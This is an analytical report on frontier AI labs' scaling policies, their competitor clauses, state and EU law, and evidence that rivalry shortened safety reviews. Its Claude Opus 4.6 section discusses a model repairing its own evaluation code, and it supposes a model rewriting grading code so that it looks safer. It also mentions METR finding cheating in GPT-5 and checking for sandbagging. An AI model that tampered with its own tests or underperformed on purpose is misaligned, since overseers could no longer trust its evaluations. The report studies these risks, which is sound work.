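Anthropic has moved further from unconditional promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each capability level to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

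A footnote in version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already contained an exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that this would add little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the footnote let Anthropic act on a forecast about a rival and did not require it to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

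Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made other companies' behaviour part of the policy's basic structure. The current version, 3.4 (2026), separates the safeguards Anthropic expects to achieve whatever others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

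The test for a release also changed. The old policy aimed to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level. Under the new one, the company publishes Risk Reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. A large enough benefit could now justify a risk that the old policy would have required Anthropic to reduce. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with safety goals. It publicly grades its progress on them but does not treat them as hard commitments.

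For less capable models, the safeguards Anthropic plans to use are almost the same as those it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could help novices make known biological weapons, the company plans to keep its existing protections and expects them to meet the recommendation. If a model could replace rare experts in designing new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend similar protections to more uses, but its recommendation calls for safeguards that even well-funded attackers couldn't reliably defeat. Meeting that standard would probably require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND.

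The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it thinks safety requires is widest for the most dangerous models, those that could do the work of all its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. For these models, Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and outside review. Its industry-wide recommendation would require a strong argument that neither a state-backed thief nor the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

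Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on what all developers do. If one of them paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It loosened its promise because of a forecast, as the footnote in version 2 would have allowed.

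This reasoning is a much stronger argument for dropping a promise to pause development than for dropping a promise to delay release, because a developer can keep improving a model it hasn't released. Anthropic could have given up the first promise and kept the second, but its old policy combined them and its new policy removed both.

Anthropic also makes some commitments that depend on its competitors. It says it aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI is within weeks of Anthropic, so Anthropic is unlikely to have such a lead for long.

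OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies have opposite defaults when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic is bound to the stricter recommendations only if it is confident that its rivals are being careful. Developers can see little of one another's unreleased models and safeguards, so they are usually uncertain, and that uncertainty favours caution only at OpenAI. But if a careless rival does appear, Anthropic's policy has an advantage, because Anthropic's own plan stays the same while OpenAI's minimum falls with the rival's standards.

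Some readers felt that Anthropic had gone back on its word. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter cites an earlier description of such policies as promises to delay deployment or development if safeguards were not ready. The commenter finds it odd to read into this an unstated exception for when other companies don't delay. The commenter also points out that the earlier text already raised the concern that responsible companies would follow rules that others ignored.

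The timing of the new version of the rules also invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. The old rules were therefore about to become more demanding when Anthropic replaced them. This doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to avoid the requirement, since it published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 anyway.

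Later revisions have not restored the pledge. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. The trust can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. These powers can help it expose a poor decision but do not let it stop a release.

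### Other developers

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the broadest clause, which could apply to every safeguard in the document. The framework presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry that would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Under this clause, Google DeepMind's own adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

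| Policy | What relaxes the rules | Evidence required | What the company must publish | What floor remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger | Safeguards stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, version 2 | A rival has passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | None stated | The overall risk from AI, including its own models | None stated |
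| Anthropic, version 3 | The stricter rules apply only if rivals follow them too | Confidence that rivals are doing so | Risk Reports and progress on safety goals | The company's own plan |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar safeguards | None stated | None stated | None stated |

In each case, the company's own leaders decide whether to use the clause. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has announced using its clause. OpenAI's clause requires an announcement, so its silence is evidence that it hasn't used the clause, but Google DeepMind could relax a safeguard in response to a rival without telling anyone.

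Meta took a different approach in its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. Once a rival's model made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model no longer met that threshold. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which dangers to track, but OpenAI compares new abilities with the tools available in about 2021.

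xAI's framework of August 2025 used numerical limits. One of them required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Such a limit does not move when a competitor releases something worse, although xAI chose the number and can change it.

### What happens if every developer has a clause

Developers can reasonably defend these clauses. A company that promises never to lower its safeguards may break the promise, or rewrite its policy to avoid breaking it, when a careless rival takes its customers. A clause written in advance at least makes the company state what would justify a change. OpenAI's conditions limit the company as well as giving it more freedom.

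Companies often rewrite their policies. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders.

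OpenAI likewise stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its 2025 revision. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique, argues that the threat may not stay as ordinary and reversible as OpenAI assumes. None of these changes relied on a competitor clause. A strict policy that its author can change at any time may protect the public less than a looser policy with conditions that outsiders can check.

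Critics object that if every company may weaken its safeguards to match a careless rival, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. In a hypothetical example, safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests at one company, 97% at a second and 90% at a third. The first two have OpenAI's clause, and the third has no safety policy. The first two could both lower their safeguards to 91% and still be more protective than the third. The first would then let through nine dangerous requests in 100 instead of one. The clause wouldn't let them go below 90%, but if the third company's safeguards slipped to 80%, the other two could lower theirs to 81%.

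OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent much of this, because if the company assessed that risk honestly, it could not make the change unless the third company's model was just as useful to attackers. The floor alone offers much less protection.

Mistakes in measurement could make things worse. A company tests its own safeguards thoroughly and fixes the weaknesses it finds, but it may judge a rival's by a few days of attempted jailbreaks. Suppose the two careful companies have both fallen to 91%, and each underestimates the other by five points. The first thinks the second stops only 86% and lowers its own safeguards to 87%. The second then thinks the first stops 82% and drops to 83%. Both are now below the careless company, though each believes it is more protective than its rival. Outsiders could catch the error only if the companies published their evidence, so OpenAI's duty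 to share information protects the public more than the promise to stay ahead. The clauses in version 2 of Anthropic's policy and in Google DeepMind's framework contain no such duty.

Rules like Anthropic's version 3 would fail in another way if every company adopted them. Each company would follow its own plan until it was sure the others had accepted the stricter recommendations, so none would have to go first, even though all might prefer the stricter rules. Anthropic recognises this problem and says the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers.

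### How far the law removes the option

The laws on frontier models in California, New York and the European Union contain no exception for a company whose rival has ignored its duties. But they mostly let developers decide how much safety is enough, and developers can still take their rivals into account when deciding.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they deploy a new model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a particular level of safeguards or government approval before release, so a company could include a competitor clause in its framework and use that clause without breaking the law.

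The law does make it harder to relax the rules quietly. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Published rules were not legally binding before 2026, but a company that ignored them now because a rival had released a model would be breaking the law.

OpenAI left the competitor clause out of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice. The framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless the company adds safeguards that reduce them enough. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

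OpenAI keeps both documents in force and uses the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond the law. If it relaxed that framework because of a rival, it would still have to meet the other document's conditions. But OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable, and it lists market analyses among the information it may use to assess them. A rival's model could therefore influence the decision, though OpenAI would have to record why it found the remaining risk acceptable.

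The European Union's AI Act goes further by imposing a duty to reduce risk. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Each provider owes these duties separately, so it can't use a competitor's dangerous release to excuse its own.

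The code of practice that accompanies the Act is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it commit to releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. The code lets companies compare models for some purposes. OpenAI, for example, says it need not update its report on a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. That comparison is with a model whose risks are acceptable, while a competitor clause compares the company's model with a dangerous one.

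New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach as California's law. Neither law specifies how long a safety review must take, so a developer can comply after a short review if its own framework requires no more.

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while they train and evaluate frontier models. This would impose the same duty on OpenAI's large American competitors, which would reduce the commercial cost of being careful. It would do less about smaller rivals, because SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company, including a foreign one that publishes its model weights, could still release first and give larger developers a reason to reconsider their own rules.

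## Evidence that competition has shortened or weakened reviews of AI models

A company can usually shorten a safety review without breaking its own rules or the law, so outsiders mostly learn of it from staff who talk to reporters, and occasionally from what the company publishes. To blame competition, they need evidence that the review was shorter or worse than it would otherwise have been, and that a rival was the reason. Reporters have often found evidence of one, but seldom of both in the same case.

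### From ChatGPT to GPT-4o

Google's managers saw ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, as a threat to their search business. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that an internal Google presentation included plans to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI, and a "green lane" to speed up its checks for possible harms. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. A month later Bloomberg reported that Google's AI governance lead had overruled members of her team whose risk assessment found that Bard wasn't ready. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

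The link to a rival is hard to dispute here, because the plans were Google's own and came less than two months after ChatGPT. It is less certain how much this weakened the review, since nobody has published how many days were cut from it. The checks dealt mostly with bias, falsehoods and bad advice. Chatbots of that time could give little help with hacking or biological weapons, so a hasty review risked less harm than it would in 2026.

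OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published the model's system card in August, almost three months after the launch.

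This account gives a length for the review, and OpenAI did not give a different one in its reply. The evidence that competition with Google shortened the review is weaker. The sources complained about a launch date in May. The date suggests that OpenAI wanted to announce before Google, but the company may have had other reasons to choose it.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping powerful AI under control, resigned in the same week. He had disagreed with the company's leaders over safety and thought safety processes had taken a back seat to products, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. He criticised the company's priorities in general, so his resignation supports the Post's account but doesn't confirm its details.

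### How months became days at OpenAI

During the DeepSeek shock of January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Company heads rarely link a rival so directly to earlier release dates. But Altman did not say that OpenAI would test its models less, and the next model it released, o3-mini, doesn't seem to have been rushed. Ten days before the post, he had thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested o3-mini and said it would ship in about two weeks. It came out on that schedule, four days after the post.

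In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its name for a system card, and published one about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model's safety before launch and considered the release experimental. There is no public evidence that a rival caused the delay.

The Financial Times published the best-known report of shorter reviews in April 2025. Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the newspaper they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week, whereas OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4. One tester called this reckless and thought the company should be getting more cautious. Another person, who had worked on GPT-4, said testing had revealed some of its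 dangerous abilities only after two months.

The Financial Times story has eight sources, more than most such stories, and the outside testers among them had less reason than staff to repeat office grievances. But it compares recent reviews with that of only one earlier model, GPT-4, which was a large step beyond anything on sale and which OpenAI tested before it had built most of its present tools. If the Post's account of GPT-4o is right, OpenAI had already cut its reviews to about a week by the year before the Financial Times story.

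OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete, a publication about the AI industry, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". If staff could not tell, outsiders are unlikely to be able to reconstruct a review from published documents.

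Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the cut from six months to one week. But if automated tests had replaced 80% of the work and taken no time themselves, more than five weeks of work would have remained. To finish that in one week, a company would have to assign about five times as many people, reuse work from earlier models, or skip some of it. Many releases since GPT-4 have been smaller steps, for which reusing earlier work is sensible. OpenAI has not published enough about its schedule to show how much time came from automation and how much from each of these other methods.

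The reason for the hurry is also uncertain. City AM attributed it to OpenAI's race to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gave a similar explanation. But one of the testers told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted its models out faster because there was more demand for them. A company can hurry to meet demand without any particular rival in mind, although much of the threat from rivals is that customers can switch to them.

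Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. In December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month. Its executives said they had been working on the model for many months and that the code red wasn't the reason for its release date. The memo is good evidence that Google's success changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but no published account shows that they tested GPT-5.2 less.

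### Chinese developers in 2026

Evidence about Chinese companies consists mostly of launch counts. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 models from ten leading Chinese companies in September 2026, while the big American labs launched or updated at least ten to 12, according to NDTV. NDTV lists five American labs, so they averaged at least two launches or updates each, compared with 1.6 models per Chinese company. The American figure includes variants and updates, so the two counts may not be strictly comparable. Even so, they don't support the idea that Chinese companies release models more often than American ones.

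Launch counts also don't show how long each company tested its models. ChinaTalk's evidence that Chinese companies rush their models out is about the time between finishing a model and selling it, which could be short because a company tests little or because it tests during training. No case with a known review time involves a Chinese developer. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's documents, thezvi judges OpenAI's and Google's system cards to be far less detailed than Anthropic's, and every other developer to be much worse on safety than OpenAI and Google. American companies therefore feature in most of the evidence partly because they publish the most and their staff talk the most.

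### How much time outside testers get

Outside testers' access to models is easier to document, because the testers often publish the dates. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, whereas METR received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. Earlier that year, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time". These periods vary too much between testers and models to show a steady trend. Writing about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, thezvi complained that Anthropic now released a model every month or two and gave outside testers only days.

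Short testing periods mattered less when models could work on a task for only a few minutes. Astra's attack on a weakened version of Chrome took 29 hours, so a tester with three days could run it twice in a row, with 14 hours left to study the results. Testers can run many copies at once, but they can apply what they learn from one long run to the next only once or twice.

The information a developer gives its testers can matter as much as the time it gives them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of METR's questions for the GPT-5 evaluation. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR also used AI to read GPT-5's written reasoning, which uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR called the evaluation a big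 step forward. OpenAI's treatment of METR therefore seems to have improved within four months of the Financial Times story, even though competition had not eased.

The dates in METR's *Featured Research* suggest how often outside assessors reach a conclusion in time to affect a release. METR published its work on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, 13 days before the public launch. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI had first limited the model to selected partners because the American government wanted time to assess its capabilities. METR published its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day that model launched. Its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 appeared on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release.

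In May 2026, three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale, METR (2026) published its assessment of part of Anthropic's February risk report. That part dealt with the danger of catastrophe if Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automated research. METR could use its impressions of the model from public use, which it would not have had before the release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Such a review can correct the developer's reasoning and improve the next decision, but it can't delay the release of the model it concerns.

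METR takes no payment from the companies, but it depends on them for access and for free use of their models. A tester that finds its access too short can say so publicly or decline to publish a conclusion, but it can't make the developer delay the release.

### Testing one version and selling another

According to Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a short personal summary, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released, and that its tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, had gaps. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the newspaper that testing earlier versions instead was bad practice. OpenAI answered that the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it launched.

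Outsiders can't check this. Later training did change Astra's control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI noticed because it tested several versions.

Anthropic described a more careful method for Opus 4.6. Unless it stated otherwise, its published results came from the final version. For dangerous abilities, it also tested several versions saved during training, including some without safety training, and used the highest score any of them achieved. Some versions were better at biology and others at hacking, so combining the best scores gives a cautious estimate of what the final model might do. The method doesn't work for conduct, because an earlier version's good behaviour is no reason to expect the same of the final one.

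Outside testers who start four weeks before the release, as METR did with GPT-5, may be testing a model that is still changing, while those who wait for a near-final version, as Apollo did with Astra, may have only three days. A developer can avoid both problems by giving testers an early version for the slower tests and then enough time with the final one to repeat the most important tests. That adds at least a week or two between the end of training and the launch, which is time that a hurried company is trying to save.

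### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure", analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". This infrastructure is the software that gives the model tasks, records what it does and grades the outcome.

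Suppose a hacking test keeps crashing the night before a deadline. The model rewrites the grading code, the crashes stop, and a tired engineer accepts the change without reading all of it. If the new code counts some successful attacks as failures, the model will look safer than it is, whether it made the change on purpose or by mistake.

Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with harmful goals of its own, could influence the tests meant to measure it. It did not think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because its training methods were unlikely to produce such goals and it had found no evidence of them. But it warned that if "development timelines remain compressed", teams may accept code they don't fully understand, and said it was working on ways to prevent this.

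Part of the evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals came from tests that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair. An online critique, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, praises Anthropic for being more open than any other frontier developer but argues that the company admitted this circularity without resolving it. The criticism is fair for those tests, but Anthropic also had evidence that depended less on the repaired code, such as what its staff saw when they used the model and what outside testers found.

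Using a different model as the checker reduces the problem. Anthropic had the older Claude Opus 4.5 search records of Opus 4.6's work inside the company, and it found cases of misbehaviour that staff had missed. thezvi suggests that Anthropic could then have tested Opus 4.6's reliability as a reviewer by checking whether it found the same cases. According to Gioino, Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to read the agents' records after the Hugging Face break-in were "super, super unreliable". METR's better experience with GPT-5 suggests that the results depend a good deal on the task, so a company that automates review needs to spend some of the time it saves checking the automated work.

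Anthropic's tests were also becoming too easy. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on one set of hacking problems, and Anthropic concluded that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress in hacking. The model's scores on AI research tests had roughly reached the point where Anthropic could no longer easily rule out the next danger level. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought that Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools then available or soon to come, though some thought it might with much better ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* highlights how much of the company's risk judgement depended on this survey.

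Relying on a survey is consistent with a hurried review, since a survey takes far less time than building a harder test. It is also consistent with a model having outgrown the available tests, which can happen without any competition. In thezvi's view, Anthropic was proceeding "on the basis of vibes", though he still expected that a proper review would have supported releasing Opus 4.6. But he noticed that the model's rate of safe answers in long conversations about biological weapons had fallen from 96% to 88%, and that Anthropic did not discuss the drop in that part of the card. Explaining an unexpected result is the kind of work that people skip under a deadline.

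Ten weeks later, Anthropic published a comment by Claude Mythos Preview on the assessment of the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview wrote that this assessment was also done under genuine time pressure and noted that some questions remained open. An AI model's opinion of a work schedule is weak evidence, though Anthropic's decision to publish it gives it some weight.

### Development at twice the speed

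Reviews can also suffer because models arrive faster. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as in earlier years (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the report as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

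METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in computing power for training, and thought that most of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Its overall estimate was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The speed-up may be limited to clearly defined tasks that a computer can grade. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look better.

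METR measured how fast the models improve, not how long Anthropic takes to review them, so any effect on reviews is an inference. For example, if a hypothetical company finishes a model every 16 weeks and spends six weeks reviewing it, the review takes up 38% of the time between models. If the company then works 1.9 times as fast and each model is as big a step as before, it finishes one every 8.4 weeks, and the same review takes up 71% of that time. At the top of METR's confidence interval, a new model would arrive every 5.7 weeks, before the review of the last one had ended.

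The company could hire more reviewers or release only some of its models. It could also keep the old release schedule and let each model be a bigger step, but then reviewers would have more new abilities to examine each time. Safety staff can use AI too, so their work may speed up along with everyone else's. Employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Progress had only doubled, which suggests that such estimates are far too high or that much of the work still depends on steps that AI can't speed up.

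Anthropic's recent schedule looks more like the faster version of the example. The Indian Express reports that it finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. At least one of them, and probably two, finished training while METR was still studying the company's data. A separate assessment published the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This warning came sixteen weeks after 15 July. Such a delay matters most for internal deployment, because staff had been using those models or their successors all along.

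None of this shows that pressure from a rival caused the faster pace, since a company that could double its speed would probably do so even without competitors. But competition did affect what the public could learn from the review. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

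Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. But he thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. His safety argument is serious, since the redacted details would help careless developers too. But readers must still trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and METR itself was uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

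### Whether rivals were the cause

The table lists the cases with their rival events. A case is strong evidence about the review if documents or the company's own words show what happened, and strong evidence about the rival if those sources show that the rival influenced the decision.

| Date and case | Rival event | Review time or change | Source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023, Google's Bard | ChatGPT | Plans for faster checks, length unknown | New York Times, Bloomberg | Strong on the rival, moderate on the review |
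| May 2024, GPT-4o | Google's conference a day later | One week for tests of catastrophic risks | Washington Post | Moderate on the review, weak on the rival |
| January 2025, OpenAI's planned releases | DeepSeek's new model | No change reported | Altman's post | Strong on the rival, none on the review |
| March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None identified | Model card about three weeks late | Google's publication dates | Strong on the lateness, none on a rival |
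| April 2025, OpenAI's new models | General competition with Google, Meta and xAI | Days, compared with six months for GPT-4 | Financial Times, City AM | Moderate on the review, weak on the rival |
| December 2025, GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | No change reported | Press reports of Altman's memo | Strong on the rival, none on the review |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day | Model helped to fix its own tests under time pressure | Anthropic | Strong on the review, weak on the rival |
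| November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic | Developers who might copy its methods | Most of the best evidence redacted | METR | Strong on both, but about publication rather than testing |

Google's 2023 plans and Anthropic's redactions are the only cases with firm evidence that a rival led to a change in a review, and neither is a documented case of a company cutting tests for catastrophic risks because a competitor was close. The reports on GPT-4o and on OpenAI in 2025 come closest to documenting this. Both rely on unnamed sources, who may be withholding their names for fear of losing their jobs but may also hold grudges. The two newspapers reported similar findings a year apart, so it is unlikely that they had just found a few disgruntled employees.

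Reporters are also more likely to hear about reviews that went badly than about those that went as planned, while companies like to publicise the occasions when they waited. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Anthropic's staff offered to finish urgent biology tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer, a delay he called "painful" because of the competition. Both sorts of story can be true, but neither shows what happens in a typical review.

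Separating the effect of rivals from other pressures is also partly artificial. When Amodei made that decision, Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Investors, customers and staff who want to see their work in use would press for an early launch even if the company had no competitors, but they grow more impatient when a competitor is about to launch. Amodei himself measures delays against competitors. According to WPXI, he called a six-week postponement of training in November 2026 "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

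In November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the companies' unreleased models too dangerous to release and feared that leaders would put profits first, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. A Bulgarian account of the same report, Vesti.bg's *Създателите на AI модели ги е страх от творенията им*, says more specifically that staff feared leaders would rather keep their competitive position than accept delays for safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The report is evidence that staff feared what their leaders would do, not that another review was shortened.

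Developers could settle much of this question by publishing these dates with each system card: when they finished the final version, when each test started and ended, when outside testers got access, and when managers chose the launch date. If launch dates regularly moved earlier after a competitor's announcement while tests got shorter, the evidence that competition weakens reviews would be much stronger. Researchers can make this kind of comparison for drug approvals because the regulator records when each review begins, is due and ends.

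## Evidence from drug approval, aviation and laboratory science

Other fields have records of a kind that AI developers don't publish. Structural biologists deposit their results in a public database that scores each one for quality, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) logs the date of every drug decision, and investigators read Boeing's internal messages after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed. The biologists and Boeing hurried because of rivals, while the FDA was working to a deadline.

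### Races between laboratories

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which helps others design drugs. Most grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model to the resulting pattern. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the first structure deposited for each of 20,434 proteins.

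They expected the most important proteins to attract the most competitors, so they needed to know how important each one had looked beforehand. They used what scientists already knew about a protein, such as its organism and the number of earlier papers on it, to predict how highly its paper would rank in citations over three years. They call this prediction the project's potential. It explains only about 18% of the variation in actual citation ranks.

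The quality scores are more reliable because the database calculates or checks them itself. They measure the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the model matches data not used to fit it, and the share of angles in the protein that are physically implausible. Hill and Stein combined them into one index.

Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely than those at the 10th to end in a race, meaning that a second team had already submitted its own structure when the first team's became public. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years after the X-ray stage, and the quality of those projects was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

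Hill and Stein tested the main objection, that important proteins may be harder to solve, by adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty. This reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. The gap also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist.

Hill and Stein's best evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that solve the structures of a wide range of proteins for everyone's use. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories, so they have much less reason to fear coming second. If difficulty were the only cause, the quality of their work on high-potential proteins should have fallen as much as it did at other laboratories. It fell by much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two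 kinds of laboratory, about 0.4 standard deviations of quality and more than four months of work, to competition. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.4 standard deviations would move an average structure from the middle of the ranking to about the 35th percentile.

Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate because the genomics groups may also care a little about being first. But the two kinds of laboratory could differ in other ways, and nobody assigned proteins to them at random.

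The genomics groups were also much faster, averaging 0.6 years per project compared with 1.7 at other laboratories, mainly because they seldom stopped to write a paper. Their structures were at least as good, so a short project was not in itself a sign of poor work. Similarly, if an AI developer says automation has shortened its reviews, the shorter time alone does not show that the reviews are worse.

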